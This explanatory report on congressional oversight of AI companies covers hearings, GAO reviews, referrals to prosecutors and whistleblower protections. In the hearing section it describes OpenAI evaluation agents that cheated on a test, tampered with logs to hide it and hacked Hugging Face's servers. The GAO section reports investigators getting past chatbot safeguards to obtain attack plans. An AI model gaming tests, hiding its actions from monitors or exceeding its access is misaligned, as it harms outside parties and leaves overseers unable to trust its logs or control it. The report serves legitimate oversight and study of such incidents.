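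A witness who invokes the Fifth Amendment may still testify under a court order granting immunity, but a subcommittee needs the full committee's approval to request one. The committee must give the Attorney General at least ten days' notice, and the Attorney General can delay the order by up to 20 more days. The order does not protect a witness who lies, and it would not stop an AI company from dismissing an insider or suing over copied files.

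### The rogue AI hearing of 30 September 2026

Josh Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing one day before OpenAI's deadline for answering his questions, so senators probably had few internal records to ask about. Nobody from OpenAI attended to answer questions.

Hawley had invited Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said that it had received the invitation the previous Friday and had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The company also said it looked forward to working with Hawley on federal safety legislation.

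OpenAI offered neither another date nor another executive in its statement, although five days is short notice for a chief executive. Its private meetings produced no testimony for the public to examine. Altman does engage with Congress. Senators questioned him at a hearing in May 2023, as The National's *US Senate holds hearing on regulating AI* (2023) reported. When he visited Capitol Hill on 29 July 2026, he said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026).

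Five other witnesses took the oath, and their main proposals differed considerably in how much they would require of AI companies. This account of the proposals draws largely on LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

| Witness | What the witness proposed |
|---|---|
| Chris Painter, president of the evaluator METR | More public disclosure of what the most advanced models can do and of incidents involving them |
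| Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research | Independent evaluators with employee-level access throughout development; monitoring; model reasoning that people can read |
| Paul Ohm, law professor at Georgetown University | A right for consumers to sue over hacking by AI agents; strict liability for serious injuries and deaths; a privacy law |
| Kurt Gaudette, senior vice president at the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos | Updated laws on sharing information about cyberattacks; a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack |
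| Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project and a former OpenAI researcher | Compulsory disclosure of incident logs; less computing power for automating AI research |

Painter gave the fullest account of the break-in. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Some found ways to cheat and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. "Hacking Hugging Face was actually just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal," Painter testified. The interference with logs makes the incident look worse than a single escape, because tampered logs are harder for investigators to trust. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Krishnan (2026) also reported Painter's call for more disclosure.

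Kokotajlo (2026), the only witness who had worked at OpenAI, said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He saw about a 50 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He warned that they could then run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face and depend on AI systems to explain what was going on.

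He had left in 2024, so he could not describe the 2026 incident firsthand. But he quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who had written publicly, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Quoting Selsam put an insider's published warning before the Senate without requiring him to testify, but it gave senators no chance to ask him how common this was.

Kokotajlo's most demanding proposal was to limit the share of computing power that AI companies use for AI research and development. He cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs this way. He suggested cutting the share to, for example, 10 percent and using the rest for safety research, useful products and lower prices. Congress would need a way to tell research from ordinary product work, because companies could easily relabel one as the other.

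Several senators worried that any slowdown would help China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, made a similar argument. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Gallego doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. That seems fair about escaped agents, but it does not settle whether China would slow its research. Kokotajlo argued that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies.

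Hawley disagreed with much of his party and with President Trump, who has urged restraint on regulation. He compared AI agents to other products and argued that their makers should pay for damage. He had announced plans for a liability bill the day before. Ohm told the subcommittee that negligence and consumer protection law might already apply, but that criminal hacking laws could be hard to use because they require proof of intent. He wanted strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if nobody can show it was careless.

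Democrats on the panel mostly wanted mandatory safety standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, said the country could not depend on voluntary commitments. AI executives had signed one at the White House the previous day, and Trump had called it "morally binding". Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about transparency and options for reporting incidents. Her questions may prove more useful than Hawley's speech, because a reporting law will need support from Republicans who are less keen on regulation than he is.

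Gaudette added evidence from outside the AI companies. An AI system had directed an attacker toward the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Gaudette concluded that AI was making familiar attacks faster and easier rather than creating new kinds, and said that many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to watch their networks.

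No witness could say why OpenAI had resumed its tests in July or how its executives had handled the employees' warnings. The panel was therefore badly suited to finding out who was responsible, though it was well suited to discussing new laws.

### Jensen Huang's testimony

Huang appeared under oath before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Senators asked how Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China. They also asked about the Singapore company Megaspeed and Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence.

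Huang's testimony was legally voluntary. *‘We want to know why’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the committee's Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, asked for a public hearing rather than a private interview, and that Huang agreed. IANS's *Ex-Nvidia chief Huang agrees to Senate appearance over chip exports* (2026) also reports that he agreed, and no report mentions a subpoena to him. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify too, but the committee later authorized a subpoena in case he did not appear on 17 December. A witness in Huang's position would know that refusing to testify might only delay the questions.

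Huang said under oath that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked whether he had misled Nvidia's board. Huang replied that he had not volunteered information about his affairs to the directors or the company. He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

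Investigators can check these answers against board minutes and phone records, and Ricketts called for subpoenas to the board members. Huang's comment about smuggling is not a confession, because he said the diversion took place after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. A Justice Department official said that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

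Scott also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records, "no matter how tangential", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, thanked Scott for holding the hearing in public. She then used her opening statement to accuse Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors. This was her allegation, not a finding by the committee.

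It is hard to know exactly why Huang came when Altman had not. Scott had proposed Huang's date about three weeks ahead, while Altman got five days' notice. Nvidia also needs government permission to export its most advanced chips, and committee members from both parties were angry. Altman's invitation came from a subcommittee chair whose views on AI conflicted with the White House's.

### What insiders told the Senate in 2024

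The Senate had heard from AI insiders before the Hugging Face break-in. On 17 September 2024, a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal questioned four people who had worked at or helped govern leading AI companies. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, testified that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

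Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told senators that building AI as capable as people was an entirely serious goal for leading companies. The other witnesses were Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Among them, the four asked for independent testing, more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Saunders also wanted employees to have someone in government to contact.

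Congress mostly responded with bills. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced one to protect AI whistleblowers. That September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another to have the Energy Department test advanced models. A year later Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the testing bill, at Hawley's hearing and in a letter to OpenAI that Blumenthal's office posted. In October 2026 House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers.

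Saunders's testimony put doubts about OpenAI's internal security on the public record almost two years before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. He had warned about people stealing models, though, not about agents breaking out of tests.

### Whether hearings inform or perform

Political scientists have studied whether committees hold hearings to learn or to get television coverage. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that the amount of analytical information varied by type of witness, and that partisan considerations could affect how much a committee turned to outsiders and which ones it chose.

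So it matters a good deal who draws up the witness list. Hawley's panel had two AI evaluators and a law professor, but nobody from a federal agency or a company that builds leading models. The witnesses could analyze the risk well, but much of what they knew about OpenAI was secondhand. A committee may also reasonably want other things from a witness. Parents who testified about chatbots in September 2025, for example, could describe the harm to their families better than a researcher could.

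In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park (2021) used transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016 to study when members grandstand, meaning that they use a hearing to send a political message rather than to gather information. Crowd workers judged a sample of members' statements, and Park used their judgments to train software that scored the rest. Grandstanding was more common among minority-party members when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. It was also more common among members other than the chair on powerful committees, and on committees whose subjects fell mainly under the president's control.

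Park argues that members with little power over policy use hearings to send messages. If that is right, Democrats had an unusually strong reason to grandstand in 2026, when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers. Democrats will have more power to write bills in 2027, although Trump can veto them. Park's data cover only the House, so they may describe senators less well.

Members may also gain from grandstanding. In *Electoral Rewards for Political Grandstanding* (2023), Park found that House members who grandstanded more tended to win a larger share of the vote at the next election.

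A senator can grandstand and still draw out facts. Ricketts told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say", which was surely meant for the cameras, but the same round of questioning produced Huang's answer about what he had not told Nvidia's board. Although an insider cannot stop a senator from making a speech, they can give the senator's staff one precise question to ask first.

### Publishing an insider's documents

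Members can also make an insider's evidence public without calling a witness. The Congressional Research Service recounts Woodrow Wilson's 1885 argument that Congress's "informing function" mattered even more than making laws. The Constitution protects some ways of informing the public much better than others. Its Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone from questioning members "in any other Place" about a speech or debate in Congress, and courts apply it to other legislative acts, such as committee work and votes.

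Mike Gravel, a Democratic senator from Alaska, tested the clause in June 1971 with the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, had leaked. Gravel called a late-night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read from the papers and placed all 47 volumes in its record. He then arranged for Beacon Press to publish them. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected what he did at the meeting and the aide who helped him with it. It did not protect the arrangement with Beacon Press, because private publication was not part of the Senate's work.

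In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), parents sued over a House committee's report on Washington's public schools that included absence lists, test papers and disciplinary records naming their children. The Court held that the committee's members and staff were immune for preparing the report and voting to publish it. The officials who printed and distributed it were not necessarily immune if they circulated it more widely than Congress's work required.

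In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court said that a senator's speech in the Senate would be wholly immune from a defamation suit, but that his newsletters and press release were not. William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, had given a mocking award for wasteful spending to the agencies that funded Ronald Hutchinson's research on aggression in monkeys, and Hutchinson sued. Proxmire relied on Wilson's account of Congress's informing function, but the Court read Wilson as mainly concerned with how Congress informs itself. Proxmire later settled for $10,000.

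Suppose an OpenAI insider gives a senator an internal memo showing that executives ignored a safety warning. The memo also describes part of a model's design and unfairly blames a manager. If the senator reads it aloud at a hearing or on the Senate floor, neither OpenAI nor the manager can successfully sue the senator for doing so, even if the insider broke a contract by copying the memo.

Posting the memo on the senator's website is riskier. The Supreme Court has not decided a case about a member's website, but a post resembles Proxmire's newsletter much more than a speech in the Senate. The post is probably unprotected even if the senator has already read the same words at a hearing. The answer is less clear for a committee's website, because a committee might need to publish evidence as part of its work, but *Doe* suggests that this need has limits.

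The clause also does not protect the senator for handing the memo to a reporter, much as it did not protect Gravel's deal with Beacon Press. If the committee received the memo in a closed session, the Senate could also punish the senator, because the clause does not stop a chamber from disciplining its own members.

A member who loses the protection of the Speech or Debate Clause may have another defense. Under a 1988 law, the United States replaces a federal employee as the defendant in many lawsuits over acts within the scope of the job. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit applied this law to a congressman who had told a reporter that an Islamic civil rights group raised money for Hezbollah. The suit failed because people cannot sue the federal government for defamation. It is less certain that a suit over trade secrets would fail, since in 2005 the same court let a drug company's suit against the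 government proceed after a federal agency posted the company's secrets online. The member could also argue that the First Amendment protects the publication of true information about a matter of public concern.

None of these protections for members extends to the insider. In *Gravel*, the Court allowed a grand jury to question the senator's aide about where the papers came from, as long as the questions did not concern legislative acts. Ellsberg faced charges carrying up to 115 years in prison until a judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct. An AI insider who leaks an unclassified memo is in far less danger of prison, but the company could still fire them or sue for breach of contract.

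A federal trade secrets law gives insiders their own, narrower protection when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A confidential report to a senator's staff that OpenAI had broken the anti-hacking statute should qualify. A memo about a lawful but dangerous project might not qualify, and a copy that the insider sent directly to a newspaper would not. Courts also generally protect hearing witnesses from defamation suits over relevant testimony, but this does not protect their jobs.

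The senator's immunity can increase the risk to the insider, because a company that cannot sue the senator may look harder for the source. Before a senator reads a memo aloud, staff should ask the insider whether OpenAI might have given each recipient a slightly different version. Quoting one sentence that many employees saw is often safer than publishing the whole document.

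## Government Accountability Office reviews

A senator who cannot issue a subpoena can still ask GAO, Congress's audit agency, for a review. A 1921 law lets GAO investigate how the government receives and spends public money, and a 1970 law lets it evaluate government programs carried out under existing law. GAO examines AI companies mainly through their dealings with the government, so an insider's disclosure is much more useful to GAO if it concerns a federal contract or a model that federal scientists tested.

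### Who can ask and how long it takes

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can start some work without a request, but most of GAO's work comes from Congress. GAO's 2017 protocols give first priority to mandates, which are instructions that Congress or a committee writes into a law, a resolution or a committee report. Requests from party leaders, committee chairs and ranking members come next, followed by requests from other members.

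GAO gives requests from ranking members the same priority as requests from chairs, which is unusual in Congress. In 2026, a ranking Democrat who could only write OpenAI a letter could request a GAO review on equal terms with a Republican chair. An insider whose only contact is a junior member should ask whether a committee leader would make the request instead.

GAO can decline a request that falls outside its authority or that it lacks the staff to handle. It also considers whether another government body is already investigating. The Federal Trade Commission and Alabama's attorney general had announced or begun inquiries into OpenAI by mid-October 2026, so GAO might have hesitated to accept a request about the same events.

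GAO's *The Report Process* and the protocols give times for most stages of a review, but no overall average.

| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| GAO accepts or declines the request | Within 10 business days |
| The request waits for staff | From no time to several months or longer |
| Staff design the review | About three months |
| Staff gather evidence and draft the report | Varies |
| The agency comments on the draft | About four weeks |
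| GAO issues the report | About 14 days after receiving comments |
| The requester delays publication, if they wish | Up to 30 days |

Recent AI reviews took between ten months and more than two years, so a request made in January 2027 might not produce a report until 2028. The requesting member can ask for a briefing on preliminary findings at any point, which may be more useful than the final report if the company is about to release another model.

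GAO normally shows a draft report to the agency and to other parties that the findings directly affect. It can skip this step when disclosing the results of an investigation would put someone at risk. A source inside an AI company should raise any such risk with GAO before the review begins.

### Which records GAO can demand

GAO has a strong legal right to federal agencies' records. *Availability of information and inspection of records* (31 U.S.C. § 716) requires agencies to give GAO information about their duties, activities and spending. If an agency delays, the Comptroller General, who leads GAO, can write to the agency's head, who has 20 days to respond. If the agency still withholds the records, the Comptroller General can report the refusal to the President and Congress, wait another 20 days and sue.

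GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that a statute specifically shields from the Comptroller General. The President or the White House budget director can also block a suit over certain internal deliberations and law enforcement files by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations and explaining why.

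GAO has seldom gone to court. In *Walker v. Cheney* (2002), a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force because the Comptroller General had not suffered the kind of injury the Constitution requires to sue. Congress reaffirmed GAO's power to sue in 2017, but an agency could still raise the constitutional objection because a statute cannot remove it.

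Agencies can also fail to cooperate and wait to see whether GAO responds. GAO spent 18 months auditing how DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting operation, handled government data. Four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage at all, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026). GAO could not determine whether the public's data had stayed safe.

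GAO's power over private companies is much narrower. It can subpoena a company's records only when it already has access to them "by law or by agreement". A committee can subpoena OpenAI's test logs because they are relevant to its investigation, but GAO would first need a statute or contract entitling it to see them. If it had one and OpenAI still refused, GAO could ask a federal court to order the company to comply.

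Congress has sometimes given GAO more power over a particular industry. An energy provision in the U.S. Code, *Powers and duties of Comptroller General*, lets GAO subpoena witnesses as well as documents when it checks information that energy companies must report. GAO has no comparable power over AI safety tests.

### When a contract opens a company's books

GAO would most likely get access to an AI company's records through a federal contract. Under 41 U.S.C. 4706, most negotiated contracts with civilian agencies must let GAO examine records that directly pertain to the contract and interview current employees about it. This access usually ends three years after the final payment.

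Agencies often buy AI models as commercial products, which the company also sells to other customers, and the purchasing rules have exempted many of these purchases from the full audit clause. The standard commercial terms have still let GAO examine directly pertinent records, but only for purchases above a price threshold, which rose to $350,000 in October 2025. They have not given GAO the right to interview employees.

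The rules have also generally exempted subcontractors that supply commercial products. If an agency gets OpenAI's model through a software reseller, GAO may be able to inspect the reseller's records but not OpenAI's.

Low prices can have the same effect. GovConExec reported that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its main catalog for agencies. In August 2025 OpenAI offered agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. A separate contract at that price would fall far below the threshold, although an order placed under a larger contract might be covered by an access clause in that contract.

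The Defense Department has also bought AI through "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most procurement law. Prototype agreements worth more than $5 million generally need a GAO access clause, except when the company has not agreed to any government audit in the previous year.

### Three requests from one disclosure

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells the ranking member of a Senate committee that managers cut short the safety tests of a new model. Government scientists examined the model before its release, and a federal agency has since bought it. The senator could ask GAO to audit OpenAI's testing, the scientists' work or the agency's purchase.

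GAO could not fully audit OpenAI's testing unless the company agreed, because no federal program required the tests and OpenAI paid for them itself. GAO could request documents and interviews, which OpenAI could refuse, or run its own tests on the released model. Those tests might show that the model is dangerous, but they would not reveal whether managers had stopped OpenAI's tests early or why.

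GAO could audit the purchase. It would have a right to the agency's contract and correspondence with OpenAI, and to any safety review the agency conducted before buying. If OpenAI told the agency that it had completed its usual tests, GAO could compare that statement with the engineer's account. A serious discrepancy might justify a referral to prosecutors.

GAO would have a harder time getting OpenAI's own test records, even with an access clause. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), GAO sought records of a drug company's research, marketing and other general costs under fixed-price contracts for drugs that the company also sold commercially. The Supreme Court held that the contracts' access clause did not cover those records, except where Merck had allocated the costs to the government contracts. OpenAI could argue that tests it ran for all its customers do not directly pertain to one agency's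 purchase. That argument would be weaker if the contract required the tests.

An agency that buys an AI product may not have asked about its safety. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and that companies sometimes introduced AI features when the agency had set no requirements for AI. Congress would learn more about the agency's carelessness than about OpenAI's from an audit of such a purchase.

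The government scientists work at a center in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until NIST began calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. GAO can therefore audit it like any other federal program.

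The center would probably have the most useful records. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give it access to their models before release, and the government later expanded the program to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft (Rozen and Godoy, *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests*). GAO could ask the center for its agreement with OpenAI, the scientists' test results and their emails with the company. These would show which version of the model OpenAI supplied, how long the scientists had to test it, and what anyone did about the results.

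The center could not refuse GAO access to records solely because they contain OpenAI's trade secrets. GAO would have to keep the records as confidential as the center does, but section 716 does not permit withholding them from Congress.

GAO could also examine who directs the center. The center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about their independence. If White House staff helped decide what to test or publish, GAO would have good reason to ask for their correspondence, but the administration could try to withhold more material as internal deliberations.

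An audit of the center seems the most useful of these requests for the engineer, but GAO would find only what OpenAI had given the center or what the center's scientists had discovered. If OpenAI never mentioned the shortened tests, the center's files could not prove that they happened. But the files might contain an account of OpenAI's testing that omits them, and a committee could then ask the company why.

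### GAO's covert test of AI models

In 2026 GAO reviewed how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy, without access to the AI companies' records. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat and ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, had requested the review.

For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators consulted experts and then chose two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two of the four most-used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to each scenario and prompted them without telling the developers.

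Every platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Each one also refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got around its safeguards with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged all four viable.

The plans contained some mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that in one case the roads were in the wrong places, and in another high walls would have made the targets hard to see. GAO also acknowledged that the information was not new, but it was concerned that the platforms had assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months.

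The test is good evidence that a determined person could bypass the safeguards of widely used models in spring 2026, but it provides little evidence about which company had the best safeguards. GAO tested each platform on only one scenario and withheld the names from the results. The method GAO described also had no comparison group working without AI, so the time saved is a judgment rather than a measurement.

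Officials from all four companies spoke to GAO afterwards, and the report includes their written comments. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts and found that about a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections toward something safer. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still obtained the harmful information.

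Anthropic accepted that a tester who lies about the purpose of a request can extract harmful content, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. It also objected to the comparison between models. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had since improved.

GAO made no recommendations in this report. It worked on the report from December 2025 to October 2026 and published it on 18 November, 33 days after its official date. The gap is consistent with Hassan using a requester's right to delay publication. Hassan is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January and has promised that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks.

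An insider could make a similar test much more informative. Someone who had worked on a model's safeguards could tell the senator's staff which kinds of request the company already knew would get past those safeguards. If GAO then confirmed the weakness, the committee could ask when the company learned of it and why it had not fixed it.

### What GAO recommends when it audits an agency

GAO's other *Artificial Intelligence* report of October 2026 was a more typical review. It examined how the Defense Department tries to ensure that its AI systems are safe and lawful. A Senate committee mandated the review through a provision in a 2024 committee report, without passing a law.

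GAO examined selected uses of AI, including systems that recognize targets and agents that act with some independence. It found that the office in charge of the department's AI had trouble coordinating the work and lacked some of the staff it needed. GAO recommended clarifying responsibilities, setting a schedule for the meetings where officials resolve problems, and addressing the staffing gaps. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

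GAO had to address that last suggestion to Congress because the department could ignore GAO's advice unless Congress turned it into an order. The review also took around two years from the Senate committee's instruction, and in the meantime the department adopted a new strategy of accelerating AI development.

### No public request about Hugging Face

No member of Congress appears to have publicly asked GAO for a review in response to the Hugging Face break-in or an AI insider's warning. Members wrote to OpenAI instead. Someone may have made a request privately, because GAO lets members decide whether to release their request letters. But once work has begun, GAO will tell anyone who asks who requested the review and what its aims are, unless the work is classified or is an investigation.

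A review could still answer some of the questions that OpenAI avoided, such as Greg Casar's about whether the company had told law enforcement of the break-in. GAO could ask federal agencies when OpenAI first told them that its agents had escaped, and what the agencies did next. The administration might withhold law enforcement files, but it would find it harder to justify withholding the center's ordinary correspondence with the company.

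## Referrals to prosecutors and regulators

A committee that finds signs of a crime in an insider's documents can make a criminal referral. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Criminal Referrals by Congress* (2022) defines this as a nonbinding communication that gives the Justice Department evidence of a possible crime and asks it to investigate or otherwise pursue the matter. Most referrals are letters with documents attached. A committee, its chair or any member can send one, usually without a vote, although the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has stricter rules.

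Members can also ask a regulator to investigate a company. They don't have to allege a crime, and they sometimes rely on little more than a news story. Or they can forward an insider's complaint without endorsing it. Forwarding takes the least work but may be the most dangerous option for the insider, whose wording could identify them, so staff should get the insider's permission first.

A prosecutor or regulator who receives a referral can ignore it. Congress can bind an agency by passing a law, but most of its other tools can only influence the agency, as Garvey and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies*. A contempt certification differs from an ordinary referral because it concerns only a defied subpoena and follows a procedure set by statute, including a vote of the full House or Senate.

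Congress came closest to ordering a prosecution in 1924, after senators learned that oil executives had secretly paid Interior Secretary Albert Fall. Both chambers passed a resolution calling for a special counsel, and President Coolidge signed it. Two special counsels then brought criminal cases, and a jury convicted Fall of taking a bribe. A similar resolution about an AI company would need President Trump's signature.

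A committee can make a referral without being convinced that anyone committed a crime. The Senate Intelligence Committee once told law enforcement only that crimes "may have been committed". The FBI's threshold for opening an investigation is similarly low. But a referral is more useful to a prosecutor if it connects each document to something the government would have to prove.

### Choosing a recipient

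The right recipient depends on which law the company may have broken and on what the insider can show.

| Recipient | A crime or regulatory breach | A false public statement | A danger that no specific law forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Yes, for federal crimes such as hacking and fraud | Only if it was part of a crime | No |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes, for the consumer laws it enforces | Yes, if it could mislead consumers | Only if the conduct is an unfair business practice |
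| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes, for securities law, including agreements that silence whistleblowers | Yes, if it misled investors | No |
| State attorneys general | Yes, for state law | Yes, if it misled people in the state | Possibly, as a public nuisance |

The FTC can act against a deceptive claim without proving that the company meant to deceive. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It has to obtain an order first, then seek penalties if the company violates it. The FTC has already subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, so a committee that found relevant documents would be sending them to an agency that is already gathering information.

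The FTC can also act against unfair practices, meaning those likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Weak security can meet this test, but Jacob Coxon's warning that AI may kill everyone would be much harder to fit within it, because the FTC would have to show that the injury was likely.

The SEC's fraud rules cover companies that sell shares privately as well as those on the stock market. If OpenAI had told investors that it closely monitored its tests while its executives had emails that contradicted this, the SEC would have an obvious reason to investigate. For some kinds of investor fraud, the SEC has to prove only carelessness.

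A congressional committee can also send evidence to the states. In 1951 a Senate committee on organized crime heard conflicting testimony about a bribe to a former mayor of New York and sent the record to both a local district attorney and the Justice Department. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, and most are elected, so they are especially useful to members who distrust the president's appointees.

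### Proving intent when software did the hacking

Prosecutors using the federal anti-hacking statute, 18 U.S.C. 1030, would have to connect the break-in to a person's intent. One version of the offense requires only that the intruder was reckless about causing damage, but the access itself must still be intentional.

A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly to benefit the company. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face's servers to get test answers, prosecutors could have charged the engineer and probably the company. But an AI agent is not an employee, and courts have no settled way to treat its apparent aims as a person's intent. The case would be easier if someone had told the agents to break in, because they would resemble any other hacking tool. Instead, OpenAI gave the agents a test, and they broke in without being told to,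 in order to cheat on it.

Prosecutors could instead argue willful blindness, meaning that executives deliberately avoided learning what the agents were doing. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that willful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The two OpenAI employees' emails don't seem to meet that standard, because an executive can know that monitoring is weak without believing that the agents will probably attack another company.

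A message written during the attack would be much stronger evidence. It could show that, after OpenAI's security systems flagged the activity, a manager acknowledged that agents were inside someone else's servers and told staff to let them carry on. If an insider had such a message, prosecutors could argue that the manager intentionally allowed the intrusion, though they would still be testing the limits of the law.

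The government might have an easier case against people who tried to hide what happened. An employee who deleted logs to mislead investigators would have acted with a human motive, while the agents' interference with logs raises the same problem of intent as the break-in. Senator Josh Hawley wants to write a law making clear that criminal hacking penalties apply to AI companies, according to Roll Call.

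### How often prosecutors bring charges

Co-Equal, a group that advises Congress on oversight, has published the best available count. Its *Congressional Criminal Referrals Precedents* (2022) lists 183 people and organizations that members of Congress have referred to the Justice Department since 1922. The department later indicted 37 percent of them.

That figure is probably too high. Referral letters are often sealed or hard to find, and researchers are more likely to know about those that led to famous trials. Co-Equal also left out a 1941 referral in which Representative Martin Dies accused 1,121 federal employees of advocating the overthrow of the government. The Attorney General called the accusations "clearly unfounded". If none of those employees faced charges, including them would reduce the share to about 5 percent.

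A referral may also have little to do with an indictment that follows it. The House committee on the Capitol attack referred Donald Trump to the Justice Department in December 2022, a month after the department appointed a special counsel to investigate the same events.

During the Second World War, Harry Truman's Senate committee found that inspectors at an aircraft engine factory in Ohio had falsified test reports and destroyed records, which resembles what an AI insider might report. The committee referred the matter to the Justice Department, which called a grand jury. But the government was paying for those engines, so the false reports cheated it directly. Prosecutors would have a harder case against an AI company that doctored a safety test nobody had required, unless the company used the result to deceive customers or investors.

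A referral can also lead to a civil case. After the seven tobacco executives testified about nicotine in 1994, House members sent the Justice Department two referrals, the second with a 107-page memorandum on the evidence. Prosecutors called five grand juries, but in the end the department sued the companies under civil racketeering law in 1999. In 2006, 12 years after the hearing, it won a ruling that required the companies to tell the public more about the dangers of smoking.

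### The complaint about OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements

On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC. They asked the agency to investigate agreements they said illegally discouraged OpenAI's staff from reporting concerns to regulators. The whistleblowers had already filed a formal complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which had received the letter from the whistleblowers, helped make the complaint public by sharing a copy of the letter with the Associated Press.

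The main legal question concerned SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which bars anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible securities violation. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI whistleblowers file complaint with SEC on illegal NDAs*. The rule is useful to an insider because the contract itself can prove the violation, so the SEC doesn't have to find someone who stayed silent because of it. The SEC also applies the rule to private companies. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy business, for making departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

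More than two years after the complaint, the SEC appears to have announced no action against OpenAI over the agreements. It rarely announces when it closes an investigation, so it may have quietly closed one or never opened one. OpenAI's statement that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions may have made the case seem less urgent. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) also describes staff losses and leadership changes at the SEC.

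The SEC still enforces the rule, however. In May 2026 it settled a case against Foot Locker, whose separation agreements let former staff help the SEC but made them give up any whistleblower money from an investigation of the company. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that the agreements still broke the rule. OpenAI's critics can reasonably ask why its old agreements deserved gentler treatment.

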